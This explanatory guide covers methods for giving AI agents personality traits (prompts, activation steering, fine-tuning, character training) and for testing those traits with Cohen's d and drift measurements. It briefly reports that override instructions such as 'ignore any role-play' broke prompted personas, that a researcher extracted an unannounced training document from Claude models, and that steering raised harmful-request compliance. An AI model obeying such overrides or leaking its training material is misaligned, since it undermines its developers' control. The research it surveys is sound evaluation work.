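A team can write a trait profile into an agent's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, or train the model. In the 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert ranks these approaches in that order, from least to most effect and effort. Training costs the most and is the hardest to undo, so it makes sense to start with the prompt and try the other approaches only if tests show that the prompt isn't enough.

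### Prompting

The quickest way to set a trait is to add an adjective, as in "You are highly assertive", to the agent's standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt. This takes a minute and works with any model, including one that the team can reach only over the internet. But the instruction is vague, so the agent may argue about trivial details, such as the font on name badges.

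*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposed a fuller method called Personality Prompting, or P². The designer starts with words that psychologists associate with a trait, such as "active", "assertive" and "talkative" for extraversion. A language model expands these words into a description of someone who has the trait, and the designer puts the description in the prompt. The method needs no training and no examples labelled by people.

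*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving traits to Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The benchmark had about 90 questions for each Big Five trait, each describing a situation. The researchers tried to produce both a high and a low level of each trait, and another model rated the answers for each level from 1 to 5. They added the two ratings, so a perfect score is 10.

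| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One adjective in the prompt | 8.39 |
| P² description | 9.43 |
| Steering | 9.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 |

The single adjective did badly on openness and neuroticism, and about as well as the other methods on the remaining traits. Its neuroticism score is doubtful because it is 7.18 in the main results but 9.54 in an appendix, and 9.54 is the P² score in the main results. Whichever figure is right, a good description came within 0.2 points of methods that require access to the model's internals.

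Explicit behaviour rules are more precise than either an adjective or a description. For the workshop agent, a designer could replace "highly assertive" with three rules:

1. Put any problem with the plan in the first sentence of the message, with the figures that show it.
2. Recommend one solution, and list others only if the user asks.
3. If the user rejects the recommendation without giving new information, state the likely cost once and then carry out the user's decision.

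A tester can read a message and answer yes or no for each rule. The third rule also limits the trait, which the adjective alone does not do. The configuration files that Garg and colleagues gave their coding agents worked in much the same way. The trait word should stay beside the rules to cover cases they miss. Rules can also conflict. A warmth rule that has the agent open by thanking the user would conflict with the first rule above, and the designer has to decide which takes priority.

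Personality prompts can affect a model's ability as well as its manner. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama-3-70B to show high or low levels of each Big Five trait. Its average score on mathematics tests was 59.8 without a personality prompt, but fell to 29.1 with a prompt for high neuroticism and to 33.4 with one for low extraversion, although being reserved should not make arithmetic harder. Li and colleagues also criticise the common practice of taking prompt wording from personality questionnaires. A line such as "You are the life of the party" describes nothing a language model can do, and a model prompted with it will score well if it is then tested on the same questionnaire.

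When a prompted personality fails, it typically disappears under pressure. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave three small models 11 different personas, then added instructions, for example to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. A user might cause the same thing by writing "just be normal with me", and the agent could lose a rule about deposits along with its tone. A team should therefore enforce its most important rules in software, for example by blocking a payment until the user confirms it.

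### Steering the model's internal activity

At each of its layers, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 of them. To steer the model, a developer finds a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait and pushes the activations along it:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the trait direction, and α sets how hard to push.

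Suppose the list had only two numbers. The developer records activations of (4, 3) and (6, 1) for two assertive replies, for an average of (5, 2). Two unassertive replies give (1, 2) and (3, 0), for an average of (2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (3, 1). If the activations for a new message are h = (2, 3), the developer can change them as follows.

| α | h' | Intended effect |
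|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | Less assertive |
| 0 | (2, 3) | No change |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 3.5) | Somewhat more assertive |
| 1 | (5, 4) | More assertive |
| 10 | (32, 13) | Probably nonsense |

The last row is far from any activations the model normally produces, so the later layers are unlikely to turn it into sensible text. Steering can also cause side effects. Here it raises the second number along with the first, so if the second number reflects message length, the assertive agent will be wordier too.

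Anthropic researchers automated this procedure in 2025 and called the directions persona vectors. Feng and colleagues used the same process:

1. From a written definition of the trait, a language model writes five pairs of opposite system prompts, 40 questions and a scheme for scoring the trait from 0 to 100.
2. The model to be steered answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, while software records its activations.
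3. The developer subtracts one average from the other and keeps the layer where steering works best.
4. The remaining 20 questions show whether adding the vector changes the answers.

The choice of layer matters a lot. When Feng and colleagues applied the vector for "careless" to Qwen2.5-7B with α at 1, the trait score was 84 at layer 20, but only 16 at layer 15 and 18 at layer 25.

Besides steering a finished model, persona vectors can be used to screen training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes doing this by measuring how far each example would push the model along a trait direction. In preventative steering, developers add the vector during fine-tuning to stop the data from shifting the trait, then remove it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audits whether this makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

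### How far the traits combine

Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. The table gives trait scores out of 100 for five of the vectors.

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23 | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Nervous | 7 | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Careless | 1 | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Dependable | 69 | 94 | 94 | 93 |
| Self-interested | 5 | 8 | 13 | 21 |

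Steering could make the model less dependable but not more, since the model already scored 94 for dependability. Steering barely made it self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But Llama-3-8B scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism with their method, so the weak effect may depend on the model or the test.

Equal increases in α don't always change a trait equally, although Feng and colleagues describe the control as linear because the correlation between α and scores on an adapted questionnaire was above 0.9 for most traits. In the table, the first unit of α adds 81 points to carelessness and the second adds 12, while for nervousness the second unit adds more than the first. A designer who wants "slightly careless" can't assume that α = 0.5 will give half the effect.

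Pairs of trait vectors could be combined with little interference. With the outgoing vector fixed at 1, changing the compassionate vector from −1 to 2 raised agreeableness from 85 to 98, while extraversion rose by only 2 points. Adding the inventive and nervous vectors together gave almost the same score on each vector's trait as using that vector alone. Results for agents made outgoing and warm, or outgoing and deliberately cooler, were also close to those expected from adding or subtracting the vectors' separate effects.

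However, the vectors are not fully independent. Feng and colleagues measured their similarity on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction). Calm and dependable scored 0.75, outgoing and careless 0.64, and nervous and careless 0.60. When they steered the model towards nervousness at α = 2, carelessness also rose from 3 to 18. They note that this side effect is predictable and much smaller than the intended one. This is somewhat reassuring for two traits, but their tests of fixed settings did not cover a full profile of five, where small side effects could add up.

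Steering also changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 25.3% of the requests in a standard test. The share rose to 29.8% when Feng and colleagues made the model inventive and to 29.1% when they made it careless, and fell to 20.5% when they made it prefer routine and tradition. A team that steers an agent to suggest more imaginative workshop themes should therefore repeat its safety tests, even though imagination seems unrelated to safety.

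### What happens at high α

Feng and colleagues did not test values of α above 2. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky, 2024) used a slightly different formula and found that only values between 1.3 and 1.4 worked in Llama 3 8B. Lower values hardly changed the model's behaviour, and higher ones produced garbled text. Even a setting that worked could produce a caricature. When asked how a company should enter a new market, the "shy" version gave an answer full of stammering, nervous laughter and worries about failing.

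These numbers do not carry over to other models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used a coefficient of 2,000 on a Gemma model and 200 on a Qwen model for the same purpose. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a coefficient of 0.5 worked for one model but made early versions of another incoherent. The right value depends on the length of the vector and the usual size of the model's activations, so a developer has to find it again for each model.

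In 2024, Anthropic showed the effect of turning an internal feature up too far. For a day, it offered a version of Claude in which the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly amplified. Lambert recalls that when asked for a love story, the model wrote about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge. Maiya and colleagues saw something similar with a sarcastic persona, which answered a question about vaccines partly in capitals and with a hyphenated phrase of more than 20 words.

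Activation capping is a gentler variant that intervenes only when the model drifts. Lambert describes it as measuring how strongly the activations point in the desired direction and adding to them only if the result is below a set floor. With a floor of 5, the method adds 2 units of the direction if the measurement is 3 and nothing if it is 6. In a long, therapy-like conversation, capping replaced a reply about wanting it to be "just us, forever" with one that warned against isolation.

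Once the steering vectors exist, a new profile needs only new values of α. But steering requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Maiya and colleagues also cite earlier findings that scores on general tests fall as steering gets stronger. A version of PERSONA that chooses α for each message seems to avoid this drop, but it set α close to zero on general-knowledge questions, so the result is only weak evidence that strong steering is harmless.

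### Fine-tuning on examples of a trait

Fine-tuning needs a large set of examples that show the trait. Li and colleagues built one, BIG5-CHAT, with 100,000 short dialogues. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts whose authors had taken a Big Five test, and used them to train five small "expert" models, one per trait, to write like people with high or low scores. They then took 10,000 everyday social situations from an existing collection and had a general model write the replies, with an expert influencing each choice of word:

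score of a possible next word = general model's score + (γ × expert's score)

The general model keeps the reply relevant, the expert adds the trait, and γ sets the balance between them. Each situation has ten replies, one for the high level and one for the low level of each of the five traits. In one situation, a man asks a woman he has just helped whether she is feeling better. In the highly conscientious reply, she suggests reviewing what went wrong so that it won't happen again. In the disagreeable reply, she accuses him of trying to get on her good side.

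Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B on these dialogues in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reply that shows the desired level of the trait. In direct preference optimisation, or DPO, it learns from pairs of replies, here one with the desired level and one with the opposite level. Training widens the following margin:

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)

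DPO teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to write. For example, if training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the margin grows from 0 to about 1.4.

The table shows average scores on a standard Big Five questionnaire, from 1 to 5. A good method produces scores close to 5 when the target is high and close to 1 when it is low.

| Model | Method | Target high | Target low |
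|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Prompt | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | Prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | Supervised fine-tuning | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training outperforms prompting, but the advantage appears mainly at low trait levels and is at most 0.4 points in these averages. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two methods, because the trained models still received a prompt naming the trait and its level. The scores reflect only how the models describe themselves. More interestingly, after supervised fine-tuning, the correlations between traits were closer to those found in people.

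The effects on reasoning are harder to interpret than Li and colleagues suggest. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B averaged 60.9 on reasoning tests when trained for high conscientiousness and 56.9 when trained for low conscientiousness. They relate this difference to findings that conscientious people perform better. But the model scored 54.5 before fine-tuning, so training for low conscientiousness also improved its score. Much of the gain came from commonsense questions, on which every fine-tuned version beat the original by about 20 points or more. The training probably helped in some way unrelated to personality, such as teaching the model to answer in the expected format.

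The training method mattered at least as much as the trait. Training for high neuroticism with supervised fine-tuning left the mathematics score almost unchanged at 59.4, but doing so with DPO reduced it to 22.1.

Fine-tuning makes a trait part of the model, so the team can shorten its prompt. But the team has to collect or generate examples, pay for the training, and repeat both for each profile and each new model. The quality of the trait also depends on the examples. The Facebook users had a median age of 22, so their posts may be a poor guide to how an assertive event planner writes. The dialogues each cover only one trait, so they do not show how to train a full profile. Fine-tuning typically fails by changing something the team did not mean to change. For example, training for warmth made models less accurate.

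### Character training at AI developers

A commercial model's default manner comes from character training, which Lambert defines as the part of post-training that builds traits, values and manner into the model. It uses ordinary training methods to shape how the model writes as well as whether its answers are right. It includes filtering stock phrases such as "Certainly" out of the training data.

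Anthropic has published the most about how a written description becomes training data. In 2022, it introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a list of written principles to criticise and revise its own replies and to judge which of two replies is better. It added character training with Claude 3 in 2024. Amanda Askell, who led the work on Claude's character, outlined the process in an interview that Lambert reproduces. For the workshop agent it would go like this:

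1. A researcher writes a trait, such as "I point out problems as soon as I have checked them."
2. The model generates messages that would bring out the trait, for example from a user who is delighted with a flawed plan.
3. The model writes several replies to each message.
4. The model ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait, and the developer trains it on the rankings.

This process uses no replies or ratings from people, although Anthropic wrote that its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

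In late 2025, references to a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced began appearing in Claude models' output, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. Anthropic then confirmed that it had trained models on the document. The document explains at length who Claude should be and why, unlike the early list of principles. Anthropic published a long constitution in a similar style in January 2026.

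OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave. Lambert contrasts this with the early constitution, which was used in training and did not describe the finished model. Users can compare a model with a specification and tell whether an annoying habit is deliberate or a mistake. But Lambert points out that a specification is only as good as the effort a company puts into making its models follow it, and outsiders can't see that effort.

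### Open versions of character training

Maiya, Lambert and colleagues published the first open version of the process, including the code and data. For each of 11 personas, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, then used two stages of training on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, a larger teacher model answered a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the small model to prefer the teacher's replies to its own. In the second stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, including biographies of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on this material was meant to fill in details the constitution leaves out.

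The second stage made the personas more stable. Maiya and colleagues took a conversation that the original model had begun in its usual manner and had the trained model continue it. They then measured how well a classifier could recognise the persona in the new reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after the second for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The trained models were also the hardest to talk out of character.

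A language model compared pairs of replies and judged the trained models more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of cases. The trained Llama and Qwen models beat prompted ones at similar rates, but the trained Gemma 3 4B did so in only 57% of cases. The judge was also the teacher model, so it may have favoured replies that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges can introduce bias, and recommend adding human raters.

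They also conclude that character training has little or no effect on ability, except when the persona is deliberately harmful. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with a "loving" persona, and to 47.9% even with one intended to be candid and ethical. Llama's and Gemma's scores changed by 3 points or less. Qwen's drop is close to the average loss that Ibrahim and colleagues found after warmth training.

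A newer proposal, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), would start before post-training. It would insert short first-person reflections, written to match a constitution, into the documents from which a model first learns language. The desired character would then appear throughout this initial training, and post-training would only have to link the assistant to that character. This fits the persona selection model, but only organisations that train models from scratch can use it.

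### Choosing the text a model learns from

Training text can also shift a model's measured traits, even when nobody has written a description of the desired character. Wang and colleagues made 11 versions of Llama-3-8B by continuing its pre-training on different kinds of text, such as legal cases, classic literature or technical forums. Each version was trained on the same amount of new text, about 69 million tokens (words or parts of words). They gave every version a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro.

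The traits changed only slightly. On a scale from 1 to 5, the original model scored 3.25 for conscientiousness. The other versions ranged from 2.93 for one trained on literature and Wikipedia to 3.46 for one trained on medical research and Wikipedia. All 11 versions became less extraverted.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models solve problems best when they are either expressive and sociable or restrained and stable, and do worse in between. They also conclude that weaker social traits help with complex reasoning, which they call a "suppression advantage". Their example is the version trained on technical forums and code, which had low extraversion and agreeableness and did well across many subjects.

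The evidence for both is thin. The original model outscored all 11 versions in 11 of the 14 combinations of subject and test, so further training mostly lowered scores. On MMLU-Pro, more extraverted models scored higher, with correlations of 0.43 in science subjects and 0.48 in social science, which fits poorly with an advantage for suppressed social traits. Neither correlation is statistically significant, because with only 12 models it would have to reach about 0.58. The original model was also the most extraverted and usually the most accurate, so damage from the extra training could produce this pattern even if extraversion had no effect.

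Wang and colleagues also trace the traits to features of the training text. They suggest that long sentences with a repetitive vocabulary make a model conscientious, as in a version trained on philosophy and law. But the most conscientious version learned from text with a more varied vocabulary than the philosophy and law text. They call these links causal, although they did not change one feature of the text while keeping the others the same. They acknowledge that all their results come from one small base model and may not hold for others. A team that trains an agent on company documents to teach it the business may therefore also change its manner, in a direction that nobody can yet predict.

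### Choosing a method

Most teams should begin with behaviour rules and a short trait description. The experiments that favour steering and training used small models, and prompting came close to fine-tuning on the larger Llama-3-70B. A team has reason to try steering or training if users keep talking the agent out of character, or if the team needs many finely graded profiles on a model it runs itself.

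| Method | Access to the model | Number of profiles it suits | Side effects to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules in the prompt | Any model | Many, with one text file each | Gaps and conflicts between rules, and loss of character under pressure |
| Trait adjective or P² description | Any model | Many | Exaggeration, loss of character under pressure and sometimes worse reasoning |
| Steering | Activations, so usually an open model | Many, once the vectors exist | Shifts in related traits and safety, and garbled text at high α |
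| Fine-tuning on examples | Open model, or a commercial one that allows fine-tuning | A few, as each needs its own training | Unplanned changes in accuracy or sycophancy |
| Character training | Open model, a teacher model and staff who can train | One or a few that must stay stable | Possible loss of truthfulness, and slow corrections |
| Further pre-training on chosen text | Open model and a large body of text | One | Lower scores on many tests, and traits that are hard to predict |

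## Testing the personality and keeping it through model changes

After building a trait profile into its agent, a team has to check that the agent behaves as specified, both at the start and after a long conversation or a change of model.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) lists three ways psychologists measure personality: self-reports, ratings by people who know the person, and direct observation of behaviour. All three work with agents, but each measures something different.

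For a self-report, the workshop agent rates statements such as "I speak up when I see a problem" from 1 to 5. This takes little effort, but it only shows how the agent describes itself. User ratings show what impression the agent makes, but users can only rate what they notice. Someone who never learns that the room was too small may give a silent agent high marks for attentiveness. To observe behaviour, a tester plants a fault in a plan and counts how many bookings the agent makes before mentioning it, much as Garg and colleagues counted checking steps. This takes more work and covers only the situations tested.

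A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a tester asks the workshop agent 20 times whether it reports problems promptly, and it says yes every time. Its answers are reliable. But if it then keeps quiet about the room in 15 of 20 test tasks, its answers are not a valid measure of whether it speaks up.

Psychologists look for several signs that a test is valid. Two tests of assertiveness have convergent validity if they give similar scores. A test of assertiveness has discriminant validity if its results do not largely repeat those of a test of warmth. It has criterion validity if its scores relate to something outside the test that assertiveness ought to affect, such as how early the agent reports a fault.

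### What questionnaires can show

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues applied these standards to 18 models. They gave each model two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 statements and one with 44, and 11 tests of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. To get a spread of answers from each model, they combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale into 1,250 versions of each test. The models rated each statement separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

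Models trained only to predict text gave answers with little meaning. The average correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.00 for the largest Llama 2 model, 0.82 for the version also trained to follow instructions, and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Larger models generally did better on discriminant validity too.

Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to set the traits, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to describe nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models, questionnaire scores closely followed the requested level, with average correlations of at least 0.80. The other traits stayed fairly stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more. Control was weaker when the prompt set all five traits at once, as a full trait profile does.

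The researchers also had four models write social media posts with the same personality prompts, and used separate software to estimate personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is good evidence that a trait prompt affects how a model writes as well as how it answers a questionnaire. But the same adjectives shaped both the answers and the posts, and a post is often another kind of self-description.

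*Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 press release from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, describes a newer study in which Sophie Körner and colleagues questioned seven mostly older models and 70 people in German about their personalities. Each model answered ten times, and its self-descriptions were fairly stable. On average, the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did.

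Ten people and six chatbots then rated the personality of each text's author. The human raters tended to score the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait, especially emotional stability. Raters who see only a flattering self-description may therefore believe it. Teams should collect ratings from people who have worked with the agent.

### When self-description and behaviour come apart

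In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaire scores predict what models do. They gave 12 models tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, they asked each model to choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad cards lost them. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to answer a moral dilemma, then asked again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the answer changed. Other tasks covered social bias and honesty about confidence.

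Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction found in people, when chance would give 50%. The researchers also told the models to be agreeable and tried to detect the instruction from their scores. It was clearly detectable from self-rated agreeableness, with a coefficient of 3.95, but not from sycophancy, where the coefficient was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Two other versions of the instruction had similarly strong effects on self-ratings and weak, inconsistent effects on sycophancy.

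The agreeable agent didn't become more sycophantic, which a designer may welcome, but the questionnaire didn't indicate whether it would. The self-ratings also changed on traits that the prompt did not target. An instruction to show self-control lowered self-rated agreeableness and openness, and raised conscientiousness even more than it raised self-control.

These results have limits. Han and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and the largest Qwen model matched the human pattern 82% of the time, which was better than chance. Broad traits also predict human behaviour only weakly, as people's trait scores rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20.

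Both studies can be right because they compared different things, and a prompt can strongly affect wording while having little effect on choices. Serapio-García and colleagues varied a trait prompt over nine levels and found effects in two kinds of writing. Han and colleagues mostly tested whether ordinary differences in self-description predict decisions.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up to *The Personality Illusion* by much of the same team, explains more of the gap. It replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the exact behaviour, such as whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in this game. The table shows how well the answers predicted behaviour in three tasks.

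| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Big Five scores had correlations of 0.07 or less with behaviour on these tasks, even in the same conversation. Across all the tasks, only 2 of the 11 models kept a clear positive link between their answers and their behaviour when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. A model that has just written that it intends to resist pressure can still see that answer, which may work like an instruction. A tester who asks the workshop agent whether it reports problems, then gives it a faulty plan in the same conversation, may therefore see better behaviour than users will. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier across conversations but did not restore the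 link to behaviour.

The gap remained even when Contreras used questions written for language models. Those scales had a reliability of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect, but the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with 151 people's ratings of their behaviour. The mismatch was clearest for caution, where the human ratings were most reliable but had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' scores. Llama 4 Maverick's answers, for example, rated it slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it much more guarded. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40.

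Agents that carry out tasks show the same problem. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared, on 23 dimensions, how 14 models described their usual behaviour with what they did in everyday tasks, and found only a partial match. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives traits from many records of agents at work instead of from questionnaires.

Developers should therefore judge a profile by the agent's behaviour, since that is what affects the user's event. A questionnaire can still show quickly that a model has ignored a prompt entirely, but relying on it alone is risky. Kruijssen and Emmons built trading agents with profiles that specified how much risk to take, but tested them only with questionnaires. A high score for matching the profile could not show whether a cautious agent traded cautiously.

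### A test procedure

A manipulation check tests whether an instruction changed the intended behaviour. A team can run one for each trait as follows.

1. **Write a prediction.** For assertiveness, it might be "The agent will report more planted problems before making its next booking." List the behaviours that should stay the same as well. Doing this before the test prevents the team from choosing whichever result looks best.
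2. **Make a high and a low version.** Keep the model, tools and all other instructions identical. A third version without the trait instruction will show which of the two has moved away from the default.
3. **Give both versions the same tasks.** Start each run in a new conversation, with no questionnaire in it. Vary the plans and the wording of requests so that the result does not depend on one phrase.
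4. **Grade the results without knowing the version.** Count events where possible. If a language model does the grading, compare a sample of its grades with people's.
5. **Calculate the size of the difference,** and repeat the calculation for the behaviours that should not have changed.
6. **Run the tasks again late in long conversations.**

The fourth step matters because models rate some traits less reliably than others. Contreras found that models' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so the models were judging mainly by length. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) found in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* that a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings for empathic language, but only 0.54 for how human-like a reply seemed.

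The usual measure of the size of a difference is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen. It divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results:

d = (average of high version − average of low version) ÷ pooled standard deviation

With equal numbers of runs, the pooled standard deviation is √[(SD₁² + SD₂²) ÷ 2]. Suppose each version of the workshop agent does 40 runs, with ten planted problems in each run. The high version reports an average of 7.4 problems before its next booking (SD 1.9), and the low version reports 5.8 (SD 2.1). The pooled standard deviation is √[(3.61 + 4.41) ÷ 2], or about 2.0, so d is 1.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.8.

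By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that a random run of the high version scores higher than a random run of the low one about 71% of the time. The team should also look at the raw difference, because even a trivial one, such as an extra tenth of a word per message, could have a large d. An extra 1.6 problems in ten, by contrast, may save an event.

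The same runs can reveal side effects. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

| Measure | High assertiveness | Low assertiveness | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported in time, out of 10 | 7.4 (1.9) | 5.8 (2.1) | 0.8 |
| Room capacities checked, out of 10 | 8.8 (1.2) | 8.2 (1.2) | 0.5 |
| Warmth of messages, from 1 to 7 | 5.1 (1.0) | 5.2 (1.0) | −0.1 |

The assertive version also checks more rooms, so some of its extra warnings may come from finding more problems rather than from being more willing to mention them. To test this, the team could give both versions the room capacities at the start and see whether the difference in warnings remains.

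Warmth looks unchanged, but 40 runs are too few to be sure. An approximate 95% range for d, with n runs of each version, is:

d ± 1.96 × √(2/n + d²/4n)

For warmth, this gives a range from −0.54 to 0.34, so the assertive version could still be noticeably colder. With 400 runs of each version, the range would narrow to −0.24 to 0.04. A team should decide in advance how large a side effect it can tolerate, and run enough tests to rule out anything larger. The formula treats the runs as independent, but comparing the two versions plan by plan will usually give a narrower range.

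### Drift within a conversation

An agent can pass all these tests at the start of a conversation and still change later in it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models began to depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the system prompt loses influence as more text is added to the conversation. For example, a 300-word prompt is half of a 600-word conversation but only 1% of a 30,000-word one.

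Reani and colleagues measured drift over much longer conversations. They wrote prompts for a sarcastic persona and for a cold one, which was to be helpful but impersonal. They sent three models the same 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, so differences in users could not explain the results. They then compared each persona's replies with the same model's default replies. The table shows the average distance from the default on 7-point scales.

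| Model | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late | Cold, early | Cold, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 | 1.16 | 2.71 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 | 1.12 | 2.61 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 3.65 | 2.97 | 2.51 |

Two of the models lost more than half of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold persona became warmer in all three. Teams that choose a plain manner to avoid encouraging attachment may therefore find that it fades as the user spends more time with the agent. Drift was stronger in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in conversations about entertainment. Because a language model wrote the scripts, the drift might be faster or slower with real users, who react to what an agent says.

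*Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports a change in the same direction. As conversations grew longer, personas' questionnaire scores moved towards those of the model with no persona, particularly when the conversation had a practical goal. The workshop agent's conversations also have practical goals.

Evidence on coding agents is harder to interpret. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity over conversations of up to 15 turns and found only slight drift from the usual assistant character in coding and writing. Drift was much greater in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. But *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found substantial changes in real coding sessions, some thousands of steps long. One model that normally said it had no preferences named Python as its favourite programming language. These findings may be compatible, since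 the first study measured internal activity in short conversations and the second scored answers to personal questions after long ones.

*ContextEcho* is most useful for its method. The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, put a question to the copy and then discarded it, so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. They put the same question to the model after meaningless filler of equal length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled a standard assistant's:

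drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

If the scores are 2.8 after filler and 2.1 after the real session, the gap is 0.7. The filler shows how much of the change comes from length alone.

In one long session, the gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. It often appeared early and did not keep growing. Coding agents periodically replace older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space, but this did not reliably reset the drift. Across 169 such summaries, the average change was only −0.03. In a September 2026 extension, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6, so newer models still differ widely.

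The measured effect depends heavily on the grader. When Ding and colleagues widened the study to 57 sessions, scores from their main grading model showed an average gap of 0.165, but scores from five grading models differed even on the gap's direction. The session used for the main comparison also came from a Claude model, so other companies' models may have been imitating Claude's style in the transcript, which is different from drifting in a session of their own.

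A short reminder of how an assistant should behave brought scores back up in nearly all the models. On some formatting tests, though, a similarly structured exchange that didn't mention the assistant's character worked just as well. Any clear new instruction may help, so a team can't assume from higher scores that a reminder has restored a particular trait.

To test the workshop agent for drift, the team can copy real planning conversations after 10, 50 and 100 messages, add a plan with a deliberate fault to each copy, and recalculate d. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the agent has lost much of its assertiveness by the time the user pays deposits. The team could then repeat the behaviour rules before each payment, or start a new conversation for each stage of the event, and test again.

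### Replacing the model

A new underlying model can change every trait at once, even if the prompt stays the same. The team should run all its tests on both the old and new models before switching, and treat a changed trait as seriously as a lost skill. The limits on what the agent will do may also change. When Reani and colleagues asked for a deliberately harmful persona, GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in all 100.

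Keeman and Keeman (2026) made such a comparison in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They gave three OpenAI models the same 14 emotional conversations, including one about panic attacks and one with a teenager who self-harms. Each conversation had ten user messages, and each model went through it five times. A language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10. The table compares the oldest model with the newest, and d is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

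| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 (0.73) | 8.83 (0.63) | 0.15 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 (2.26) | 9.20 (1.03) | 0.45 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 (1.05) | 9.28 (1.56) | −0.32 |

Empathy hardly changed. The newer model was better at recognising danger but more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. Because most scores are close to 10, d is only a rough guide, but the rank-based measure Keeman and Keeman used shows the same pattern.

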